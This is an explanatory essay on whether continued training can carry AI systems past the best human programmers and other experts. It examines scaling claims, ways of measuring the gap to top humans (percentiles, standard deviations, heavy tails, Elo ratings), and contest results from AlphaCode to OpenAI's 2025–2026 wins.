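# From average to superhuman: whether continued training carries AI systems past the best humans in coding and other skills

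## The claim and its four premises

Companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, often describe their progress by comparing their systems with increasingly skilled people. A system starts out about as good at some task as an ordinary person. More training takes it past competent people and then past experts, and the companies expect further training to take it past the best person alive. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described progress in a similar way in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, with code already further along.

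Programming contests allow a more exact version of the claim. Entrants write programs to solve a set of problems, and the programs must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. The results feed public rankings, so "better than the best human" means better than a particular person.

### Altman's ranks and his forecast

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described his company's progress in competitive programming at a question-and-answer session with students at the University of Tokyo on 3 February 2025 (UTokyo GlobE, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring "new scientific knowledge"*, he said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers), was "a top 1 millionth competitive programmer in the world". By December 2024, o3 ranked 175th. Altman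 said internal testing now showed "around 50" and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

Weil told the story slightly differently on a podcast that year. Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* reports that he ranked o1-preview, an early release, as the millionth-best coder and o1 itself as roughly the thousandth, and gave o3 the same rank as before, 175th. He also estimated that the world has about 40 million coders, which would put the millionth in the top 2.5 percent, so these ranks start above the average.

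o3's rank of about 175th is an estimate from its rating on Codeforces, a website that runs contests and rates entrants by their results, not a finishing place in a contest. *o3 oh my*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the conversion. o3 had a rating of 2727, and a human with that rating would have ranked about 175th.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what "number one" means. In September 2025 OpenAI's models solved more problems than any human team at a collegiate world final, but Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human Coders*, still counted at least a few dozen people ahead of the top models on Codeforces. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI won outright against the human finalists in the exact-algorithms division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming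 contest* (2026). Altman's forecast, which he hedged with a "maybe", was therefore right if the collegiate result counts, but early if "number one" means beating the best individual programmers.

He said in Tokyo that the new training method "doesn't get better at everything", and he called the latest model "not so good" at inventing new algorithms, physics or biology. He expected that ability to come with "the next two orders of magnitude", a further hundredfold increase in scale. According to dev.ua's report on the talk, however, the two executives also told the students that people will no longer be able to compete with AI in mathematics, programming or physics.

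### What "more training" consists of

The claim is about iterative improvement, meaning more computation, more data, better algorithms and repeated rounds of training, without a new kind of system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the routine as "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". Amodei holds that very little matters beyond the ingredients he listed in a 2017 memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis": raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and some measures to keep the numbers stable. Replacing the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models share, would fall outside iterative improvement. A new training stage for the same network is harder to classify, and whether the claim holds depends a good deal on how it is classified.

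In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust a network's initially random settings over trillions of examples to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human text and code. The breadth of this data matters as well as its volume. Amodei recalls that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow set of literary text, generalized poorly to other kinds of writing, and that generalization began when GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web.

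Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, usually follows. The model attempts a task, an automatic check called the verifier accepts or rejects the result, and the training algorithm makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely next time. For a contest problem, the verifier is a test suite that runs the program. In eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI compared the process to how a person works on a hard problem, trying things, running into dead ends and correcting course.

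Inference compute is the computation that a trained model uses to answer a question. The model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and picking one. Contest systems use it alongside training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with a large collection of problems and synthetic worked reasoning, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards from running the code, and finally refines the answers repeatedly at test time. The paper reports that one of its systems surpassed the highest human score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world contest for school students. A system's rank against humans therefore depends on its inference compute as well as its training, and more inference compute may raise that rank without further training.

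Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, measured as the amount that older methods would have needed for the same performance. If a developer adopts an algorithm that needs a tenth of the compute and also uses ten times the hardware, effective compute rises a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude. Altman made a claim of this type when he said that reasoning models reached scores he had expected only from GPT-6, with much smaller models. However, the compute a new method saves differs from task to task. If the method helps with mathematics but does little for prose, no single figure for effective compute describes the gain.

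Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, contains open-source codebases with real bug reports, and a model scores when its change to the code fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Developers also use contests this way. El-Kishky called them "a way to benchmark progress" rather than an end in themselves. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a contest has new problems each time and human opponents.

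### Three meanings of "smooth"

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* contains the phrase "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January 2026. Lockwood, who copied the passage into his notes, remarked that the increase is jagged close up and smooth only at large scale. "Smooth" is also ambiguous in another way, since progress can be steady over calendar time, steady per unit of compute, or achieved without changing methods. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

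A forecast with a date, like Altman's, depends on steady progress over calendar time. Anthropic's best evidence for this is the length of task that models can reliably complete on their own, which has lately doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is regular enough to extrapolate, though extrapolating the earlier trend would have given too low an estimate.

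Steadiness per unit of compute is a different matter. Altman's short essay *Three Observations*, from which Willison (2025) was quoting on 9 February 2025, puts a model's intelligence at roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. In symbols:

$$I \approx k \log_{10} R$$

where $R$ stands for the resources and $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Going from 10 units to 100 buys the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000, at a tenth of the price. If $R$ grows by a constant factor every year, $I$ rises along a straight line. If the growth of $R$ slows down, so does progress over time, even though the formula holds exactly as before. The steady calendar trend therefore rests on resources that keep multiplying. Some of that multiplication comes cheaply, since Altman also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year.

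Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power. Read literally as a claim about how capability depends on compute, this contradicts the logarithmic relation between $I$ and $R$. The two are consistent if Amodei means growth over time and measures capability in a different unit. For example, if the length of task a model can manage doubles with every fixed step in $I$, then task length grows as a power of $R$, and it grows exponentially over time as long as $R$ does.

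Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the logarithmic rule holds for reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out to Amodei that no scaling law for reinforcement learning is public, whereas pretraining had public trends across many orders of magnitude. Amodei then told him that performance in reinforcement learning is log-linear in the length of training, on contest mathematics and on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

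The record is not smooth in the remaining sense, which is that the method never changed. Altman called pretraining the "old world" and credited the new way of training for the jump in programming. Amodei sees less of a change. He regards reinforcement learning as the same scaling with a different objective, and thinks pretraining still yields gains. If he is right, developers can expect to continue the curve by doing more of what they already do. But if the curve stayed straight because a new method arrived as gains from the old one were slowing, continuing it depends on more new methods arriving. Lockwood compares the situation to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which he thinks survived by being reinterpreted.

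### The premises, and what would count against them

Altman offered ranks and a forecast, without an argument to connect them. An argument that runs from the ranks to a superhuman programmer, and from there to other skills, needs four premises:

1. Each round of training moves systems up the human ranking by a fairly steady amount.
2. Nothing in the training method depends on where the best human stands.
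3. The stretch from the top percentile to beyond the best human is no harder than the stretches already covered.
4. What holds for tasks with an automatic check holds for other skills.

There is little dispute that performance improves with continued training. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that more reinforcement learning together with more inference compute consistently raised performance, until it nearly matched the best humans. The size of each improvement is less clear. In Weil's version, the rank number falls a thousandfold and then about sixfold. Altman's internal result adds a fall of three and a half times, and reaching first place required a further fiftyfold fall. These ratios are unequal, but rank may be the wrong scale for measuring progress. The result of a single contest is an even worse measure. CNews' *ИИ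 впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese startup Sakana AI won one AtCoder contest in December 2025 after finishing anywhere from 8th to 53rd in earlier ones, and that its overall rating matched about 66th place.

The premise of steady steps would be doubtful if equal increases in effective compute produced smaller and smaller gains in skill, measured on a scale with a defensible unit. The conclusion might still hold, because shrinking gains can add up to any total, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does, and the superhuman programmer would then only be delayed. But shrinking gains can also approach a ceiling, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... does, which may rule out a superhuman programmer.

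The premise that training does not depend on the skill of the best humans is most plausible for RLVR, because a test suite accepts a correct program whether or not any person could have written it. The premise is much less obvious for pretraining, which has human text as its target. It would be strong evidence against the premise if systems levelled off near the skill of the people whose work they had learned from, despite more compute and a sound verifier. A shortage of usable problems above a certain difficulty would also be strong evidence against it if only the best humans could write and check such problems, because training would then depend on human skill through its tasks.

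At the top of the skill range, one of Anthropic's internal tests can measure performance well beyond the human mark. A model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The models did not visibly slow near that mark, but it represents a skilled person's working day, and the best optimizer in the world might do much better with a month. The premise would be weaker if scores bunched up just below the best humans while the compute needed for each further gain rose steeply. Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential curves could turn out to be S-curves, and that scaling may not produce the judgement that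 separates a great researcher from a competent one. It thinks this unlikely and reports no bend so far, though it has an obvious interest in the curves not bending.

Developers hedge most when they extend the claim to other skills. Amodei claims "similar gains" in biology, law, translation and many other fields, but gives no common measure for comparing them with the gains in code. When Patel pressed him, he was very confident about tasks with verifiable results but had "a little bit of uncertainty" about tasks without them, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel saw this distinction as a warning sign. He suggested that if training really generalized, it should matter less which tasks can be verified, and companies would have less reason to build separate practice environments for each office program. Amodei answered that developers want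 variety in these environments for the same reason they want it in pretraining text, because the model generalizes from it to skills that nobody trained. He said this was already happening.

If Amodei is right, training on checkable tasks should also improve work that only a human can judge, including work the model was never trained on. If scores instead rise only where a verifier exists, as Patel worries, beating the best humans at programming contests would show superhuman skill only at those contests and very similar tasks.

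## Percentiles, ranks and the meaning of superhuman

Testing the premises about steady steps and the last stretch to the top requires a measure of how far apart two performers are. AI results are often reported as percentiles, which don't measure that distance.

A percentile is the share of a particular group that a performer beats. Someone who beats 99 percent of a school chess club and someone who beats 99 percent of the world's grandmasters are both at the 99th percentile of their group. A player's percentile can rise without any change in their play if beginners join the group. A percentile also depends only on order, so a narrow lead over the next person counts the same as a large one.

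### Distances in a profession of two million

Suppose that a profession has 2 million members and that their skill follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve in which most people are close to average and numbers thin out quickly on either side. The standard deviation, or SD, describes how wide the curve is: about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. A person with rank $r$ among $N$ people then stands $z$ SDs above the average, where

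$$z = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)$$

and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$.

In a profession of 2 million people, a member at the 80th percentile ranks 400,000th and is 0.84 SD above the average. A member at the 99th percentile ranks 20,000th and is 2.33 SD above the average. The best member is about 4.9 SD above it. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from an AI safety organisation, uses a profession of the same size and also puts its best member just under 5 SD above the average.

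The climb from the 80th percentile to the 99th is therefore 1.5 SD, and the climb from the 99th to the top is 2.6 SD. Percentiles hide this difference because the first climb covers 19 points and the second only one. Ranks exaggerate it, since the rank number falls by a factor of 20 in the first climb and 20,000 in the second. If each SD takes about the same amount of training anywhere on the curve, the second climb should take about 1.7 times as much training as the first.

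The mismatch between ranks and SDs grows toward the top:

| Rank among 2 million | Percentile | SDs above average | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90 | 1.28 | |
| 20,000 | 99 | 2.33 | 1.04 |
| 2,000 | 99.9 | 3.09 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 99.99 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 99.999 | 4.26 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 99.9999 | 4.75 | 0.49 |

A system that cuts its rank number tenfold with every version gains less skill each time, if SDs are the right unit, while a system that gains one SD with every version cuts its rank number by larger and larger factors. The same record can therefore look steady on one scale and like a slowdown or a surge on the other.

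Converting OpenAI's competitive programming ranks to standard deviations changes the relative size of the steps between them. If there are 40 million coders, as Kevin Weil estimates, the millionth is 1.96 SD above the mean, the thousandth 4.06 and the 175th 4.45. Altman's "around 50" comes to 4.71, and first place to 5.45. The step from the millionth place to the thousandth covers most of the distance from the millionth to first. The remaining step, from 50th to first, is 0.74 SD, which is more than the previous two steps combined. These figures are rough, because the ranks of 175 and 50 come from contest entrants, and the conversion assumes that none of the millions of coders who never enter would have ranked higher.

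The skill level of "the best human" also varies slightly by chance. In repeated random draws of 2 million people from the same normal distribution, the best person would land between 4.7 and 5.4 SD above the mean nine times out of ten, so a system could pass the best living practitioner and still fall short of the best of the previous generation.

Percentiles and ranks can't measure how far a system surpasses the best human, because percentiles stop at 100 and ranks stop at 1. Redwood Research extends the scale by imagining extra Earths, each with its own 2 million practitioners. Someone 6 standard deviations (SD) above the median would be the best across about 500 Earths, and someone at 7 SD the best across about 400,000. Redwood guesses that human variation ends at around 7 to 9 SD. If so, placing a system at 11 SD extrapolates the bell curve beyond any person who could exist, and the meaning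 of that figure depends on whether skill follows the curve.

### If skill has a heavy tail

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) puts the chance of a draw more than 3 SD above the mean at about 0.0014. It calls a random variable $X$ light-tailed if the average of $e^{tX}$ is finite for some positive $t$, and heavy-tailed if large values are common enough to make that average infinite for every positive $t$. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed, is heavy-tailed. So are power laws, in which the share of people above a level $x$ falls as $1/x^{\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha$.

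The table below compares the three positions in the same profession of 2 million people. The lognormal column assumes that the natural logarithm of output has an SD of 1, and the power-law column assumes $\alpha = 2$.

| Position | Normal (SDs above average) | Lognormal (multiple of median) | Power law (multiple of median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 0.84 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 10 | 7.1 |
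| Best | 4.89 | 133 | 1,000 |

In both heavy-tailed cases, a person at the 99th percentile produces about four and a half times as much as one at the 80th. The best person produces 13 times as much as the 99th percentile under the lognormal, and 141 times as much under the power law. A system that matched the 99th percentile would be much further below the best person than under the bell curve.

The power law also changes which scale makes sense. When $\alpha$ is 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so output can't be measured in SDs. Ranks work better, because dividing the rank number by ten always multiplies output by the same factor, which is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, in this example.

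Some evidence suggests that real performance looks like this. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that individual performance follows a power law. Their largest study counted the articles that 490,185 researchers had published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. A power law fitted the data better than a normal curve in all 54 fields.

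That is weaker support for a power law than it sounds. The sample includes only people with at least one such article, so the counts have a hard floor and no lower tail, and a bell curve was bound to fit them badly. Comparing two curves also doesn't rule out others, such as the lognormal. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme departures from normality may come from the performance measures O'Boyle and Aguinis used. They list seven criteria a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it.

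Output and skill can also have different distributions. In the lognormal example, output is heavy-tailed but its logarithm is normal, so "4.9 SD above average" and "133 times as productive as the median" may describe the same programmer. The multiple probably matters more to an employer. We can't use either figure to work out how much training the last stretch needs until someone measures how much training improves performance on that scale.

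### What a rating adds

Chess players have a measure of distance that needs no assumption about how skill is spread across a population. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a number based on results against other rated players. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Take ratings of 2,700 and 2,500. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so $E_A = 1/1.316$, or about 0.76. A should collect about 76 points from 100 games. A player rated 1,500 should do equally well against one rated 1,300, since only the gap enters the formula.

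After a game the system changes A's rating by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score, $E_A$ is the expected score and $K$ sets how fast ratings change. Ratings therefore settle where average results match expectations. With $K = 20$, beating the player 200 points below raises A's rating by about 5 points, and losing lowers it by about 15.

This gives the unit a testable meaning. A gap of 200 points corresponds to odds of about 3.16 to 1. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 points above C, then A is 400 points above C, the odds multiply to 10 to 1, and A should score 91 percent against C. If A scores only 80 percent against C over many games, the single scale does not fit these players.

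Unlike a percentile, a rating shows how far apart neighbouring players are. Ten players near the top may have almost identical ratings, so a system could pass all ten while improving very little. A rating can also keep rising past the best human. A system rated 400 points above the human champion should score 91 percent against that person, and one rated 800 points above should score 99 percent, but both are at the 100th percentile.

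Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players who produced them. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change the predicted result of any game, and ratings from two separate pools can't be compared without games between them. If a system wins every game, the results set a lower bound on its rating but no upper bound. Codeforces and other programming contests rate entrants on a related principle, although entrants compete by solving the same problems rather than by playing each other.

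### How the comparison group changes the result

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, where half the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from written work. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared that same score with the scores of different test takers.

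| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The examiners publish no official percentiles. Martínez found that a score of about 300 reaches the 90th percentile only on a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower, with a median of about 264 points in February and 282 in July.

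No chart existed for first-time takers or for those who passed, so Martínez constructed one. He assumed a normal distribution, took its mean of 287.6 from official data and worked out its SD from the pass rate in New York. About 31 percent of this distribution lies below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 beats 62 percent of first-timers, so it beats 31 of the 69 in every hundred who pass, which is 45 percent. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, a figure that its own table assigns to a score of 300.)

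He defends the assumption of a normal distribution partly by arguing that standardized tests aim for one. That makes the assumption reasonable for this exam, but it also means that the bell curve is partly a product of test design, so finding one in exam results is weak evidence about how legal skill is distributed. His table also shows that the same gain in points raises a candidate's percentile less near the top. Going from 290 to 320 points lifts a first-time candidate from the 53rd percentile to the 82nd, while going from 340 to 370 lifts one from the 93rd to the 99th.

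The researchers who ran the original simulation reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He replicated their multiple-choice result, with 75.6 percent of answers correct compared with their 75.7. He trusts the essay scores less, because the graders used no official rubric and had no training as bar examiners. GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depends on the prompt. It answered 70.9 percent correctly with a bare instruction and 79.5 percent with worked examples and a tailored prompt, which moved it from the 64th percentile of first-time test takers to the 87th.

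GPT-4 is an old model, so these figures don't describe current systems, but they show that the same exam score can be reported as anything from "below the typical lawyer" to "top 10 percent". The gap between the two halves of the exam is also relevant to the fourth premise. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile on the half scored with an answer key and at the 15th on the half scored by human graders.

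### One scale for all of humanity

Comparing results across many tests would be easier if every test used the same reference group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, chose the whole population of the world. They place a question by the share $p$ of all people who would answer it correctly:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Each additional level divides the share of people who can answer by 10.

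Romero and colleagues started from ADeLe, an existing set of rubrics for rating how much a question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model reads each question and assigns the levels. The rubrics assume as a rule of thumb that each level is ten times rarer than the one below, and the researchers wanted to test this. They needed $p$, which nobody has measured because nobody has given such a test to a random sample of humanity.

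The questions came from five sources and had known human success rates. PISA tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, and TIMSS tests younger schoolchildren in mathematics and science. ICAR is a public collection of reasoning tests, and UK Biobank, a large health study, gave British adults a two-minute reasoning test. For ReliabilityBench, 189 residents of the United States and Britain answered questions that researchers also gave to language models.

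A language model then received each question, a description of the people who had attempted it and their success rate, and had to estimate the rate for the world's population. For example, 19 percent of students had correctly answered one PISA question about walking speed. From that figure, the model had to estimate how a randomly chosen person would do, allowing for differences such as age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

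The rule of ten was wrong for most abilities. One step up in "volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs for a task, makes success about 32 times rarer, while one step up in comprehension makes it only 1.6 times rarer. If level 5 means that one person in $B^5$ succeeds, as the paper defines it, where $B$ is the factor for each step, then level 5 is one person in 33 million for volume and about one in ten for comprehension. A system that scored 5 on both would be nearly unmatched in volume but quite ordinary in comprehension. The paper reports that once the scales are comparable, current AI systems score higher in knowledge than in other abilities.

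These bases are rough. The straight line behind the comprehension figure explains 43 percent of the variation in average difficulty between levels, and for social understanding the line slopes the wrong way. Any judgement about superhuman performance would have to rely on the top of each scale, which is also the least certain part because school tests contain few questions that only one person in a million can answer.

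The language model's estimates are a bigger problem. Romero and colleagues tested them by giving the model results from one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asking for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. This worked well on ICAR, where the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. On TIMSS, however, the estimates had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, while the unadjusted subgroup rates averaged 0.83, so the model's adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. The correlation was about 0.59 for a cluster of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 for one that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

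The paper presents this pattern as a measure of cultural distance. It is also a reason to distrust the method for its main purpose, because most of the world's people live outside the countries where it works. Nobody knows the true rates for all of humanity, so the models' extrapolations from a sample can't be checked against them, and the models disagree. On 57 TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' actual rates by about 9 percentage points on average, while the four other models' estimates differed by 43 to 45.

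Even perfect estimates would only compare AI with the world's population, which includes infants and people with dementia. The paper notes that this makes "human level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with educated, healthy adults would. In Martínez's results, the model's percentile fell as he narrowed the comparison group toward working lawyers. Someone deciding whether to hire a lawyer or use a model needs the comparison with working lawyers.

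### Thresholds for "superhuman"

"Better than humans" can mean several things. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. A system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms 100 percent of humans. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults. The scale rates narrow tasks and general ability separately.

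The levels are unevenly spaced. In the profession of 2 million, they are at 0, 1.28, 2.33 and 4.89 SD above the average, so the gap between exceptional and superhuman is larger than the gap between the median and the 99th percentile. The superhuman level also depends on the size of the group. The best of 200 specialists is at about 2.6 SD, so if both groups have the same average and spread, beating all the specialists takes much less skill than beating everyone in the large profession.

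A single win is weak evidence that a system is superhuman. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players, at the 99th percentile, and reserve "superhuman" for later programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero. They call these placements approximate, but winning one match is still different from being reliably better than anyone. Similarly, a contest winner has beaten only the people who entered, on that day's problems.

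One could instead require a system to beat the best team. This is normally harder than beating the best individual, because teams can divide the work and check each other, and it is more relevant for large projects. But the difficulty depends on who may join the team. When OpenAI's models beat the student teams at the collegiate final, dozens of individuals still ranked above the top models on Codeforces.

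Evaluators must also choose whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest it may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. A threshold set this way rises as the tools improve. If the human may use the system being tested, the system can outperform the human only where the human's involvement makes the result worse.

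Time and cost also matter, because extra inference compute can raise a system's rank. A fair comparison might give both sides the same number of hours or the same budget, and that choice can change whether the system counts as superhuman. Redwood Research imagines AI researchers that are each about as good as the tenth-best human but work 50 times as fast. Each would produce work no better than the best human's, but would probably get far more done in a week. A system that beats the champion only after spending a thousand times the champion's fee passes the test against the best individual but fails the one at equal cost.

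A pocket calculator shows that "superhuman" can mean very little. It multiplies long numbers better, faster and more cheaply than the best individual or the best team. Yet it has no advantage over a person with a calculator, and Morris and colleagues classify calculator software as "No AI", below the first level of their scale. People stopped competing with machines at arithmetic because everyone who needed the skill could use a calculator.

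A strong chess engine passes more of the tests. It beats the best player, would almost certainly beat a committee of grandmasters, and needs less time than they do. Comparing it with a grandmaster who can use an engine is harder, because a grandmaster who simply plays the engine's moves is as strong as the engine. It is unclear whether the grandmaster can improve on any of those moves. Chess also has a rating scale that can cover both engines and humans, so the size of the engine's lead has a definite meaning.

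Suppose a system wins programming contests but cannot run a software project. It is better than the best human at solving well-specified problems in a few hours. A project also requires deciding what to build, learning what the users need and keeping the code working for months while other people change it, and the system might be worse at that work than the median professional. Both ratings are correct because they describe performance on different tasks. The contest win counts only toward a narrow rating in Levels of AGI, because a general rating depends on the level a system reaches across most tasks.

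## Programming contests from the average entrant to the winner

Between December 2021 and July 2026, AI systems went from the middle of the field in programming contests to first place. The early results come from simulations, in which researchers ran a system on past contests and estimated where its score would have placed it. Most of the later results come from live contests.

### AlphaCode, o1 and o3 in simulated contests

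*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaCode, the first system to rank near the middle of the entrants in programming contests. The researchers trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on past contest problems with their solutions. For each new problem, the system wrote up to a million candidate programs and discarded the roughly 99 percent that failed the example tests printed with the problem. It then ran the rest on inputs generated by a second model, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

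Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on the ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants. It placed in the top 54.3 percent on average, slightly below the median entrant, with individual results ranging from the top 21 percent to the top 74 percent. Its estimated rating of 1238 was nevertheless higher than that of 72 percent of the people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The researchers suspect that stronger competitors enter more often, which would make the field in a given contest better than the membership as a whole.

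Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report*, from 2023, describes a successor to AlphaCode that also drew a million samples and submitted at most ten. It solved 43 percent of 77 problems, compared with 25 percent for AlphaCode, and placed on average at an estimated 85th percentile of entrants. TechCrunch reported that the problems came from 12 contests in Codeforces' Division 2 or the harder combined division.

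In a harder test, El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI simulated 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024 that were open to Division 1, the stronger tier of entrants. GPT-4o, a general model that answers without reasoning at length first, had an estimated rating of 808, at the 11th percentile of active users. o1-preview reached 1258 (62nd percentile), o1 reached 1673 (89th), and an early version of o3 reached 2724 (99.8th). GPT-4o ranked well below AlphaCode, although it was two years newer, because AlphaCode was specialized for programming contests and had a million tries per problem. The rise from average entrant to winner therefore spans two lines of work, specialized systems and general models, and the general models started lower.

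Codeforces also rates its problems by difficulty. El-Kishky and colleagues list o3's result on every problem, and sorting the list by rating gives this:

| Problem rating | Problems | Solved by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2000 | 38 | 37 |
| 2000–2499 | 22 | 20 |
| 2500–2999 | 18 | 13 |
| 3000 and above | 24 | 3 |

o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems, or 72 percent, while the very best humans solved more than 85 percent. Almost everything it missed was at the hard end. A 2025 study by olympiad medalists, who built a benchmark of contest problems called LiveCodeBench Pro, found a starker version of the same pattern. According to *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), frontier models in that study solved none of the hard problems that human experts can solve. The medalists credited the models' good scores elsewhere to precise implementation and the use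 of tools, and not to superior reasoning.

### Live contests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's first live result was much weaker than its simulated ones. The company trained o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions on each. It scored 213 out of 600 points, at the 49th percentile. The same system had reached the 98th percentile in simulated Codeforces contests.

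Much of this difference probably comes from the comparison group, since countries select their olympiad teams while anyone can enter a Codeforces contest. The scoring also differs, because the olympiad gives partial credit for subtasks, which are versions of a problem with easier limits on the input. The Decoder reports that a year later, an OpenAI system ranked sixth at IOI 2025, behind five of the 330 human participants.

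AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds an annual final with two divisions. In the algorithm division, a program must compute exact answers, and each problem is either solved or not. In the heuristic division, everyone works on one optimization problem, such as planning deliveries, whose best answer nobody knows, and better solutions score more. OpenAI entered a model in the July 2025 heuristic final against 12 human finalists. The model worked for ten hours without help and led for most of that time. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, then overtook it and won by about 9.5 percent, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

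The 2025 world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gave entrants five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model both wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. An ICPC judge evaluated OpenAI's entries in parallel with the students' entries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, including one that no human team solved.

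Other developers reached a similar level on college problems within months. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) covers five ICPC contests from late 2025, including the world final. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro solved 73 percent of the problems with at most eight attempts at each and no tools, enough for a gold medal in all five. The tests took place after the contests, so the model did not have to finish in the time allowed to contestants.

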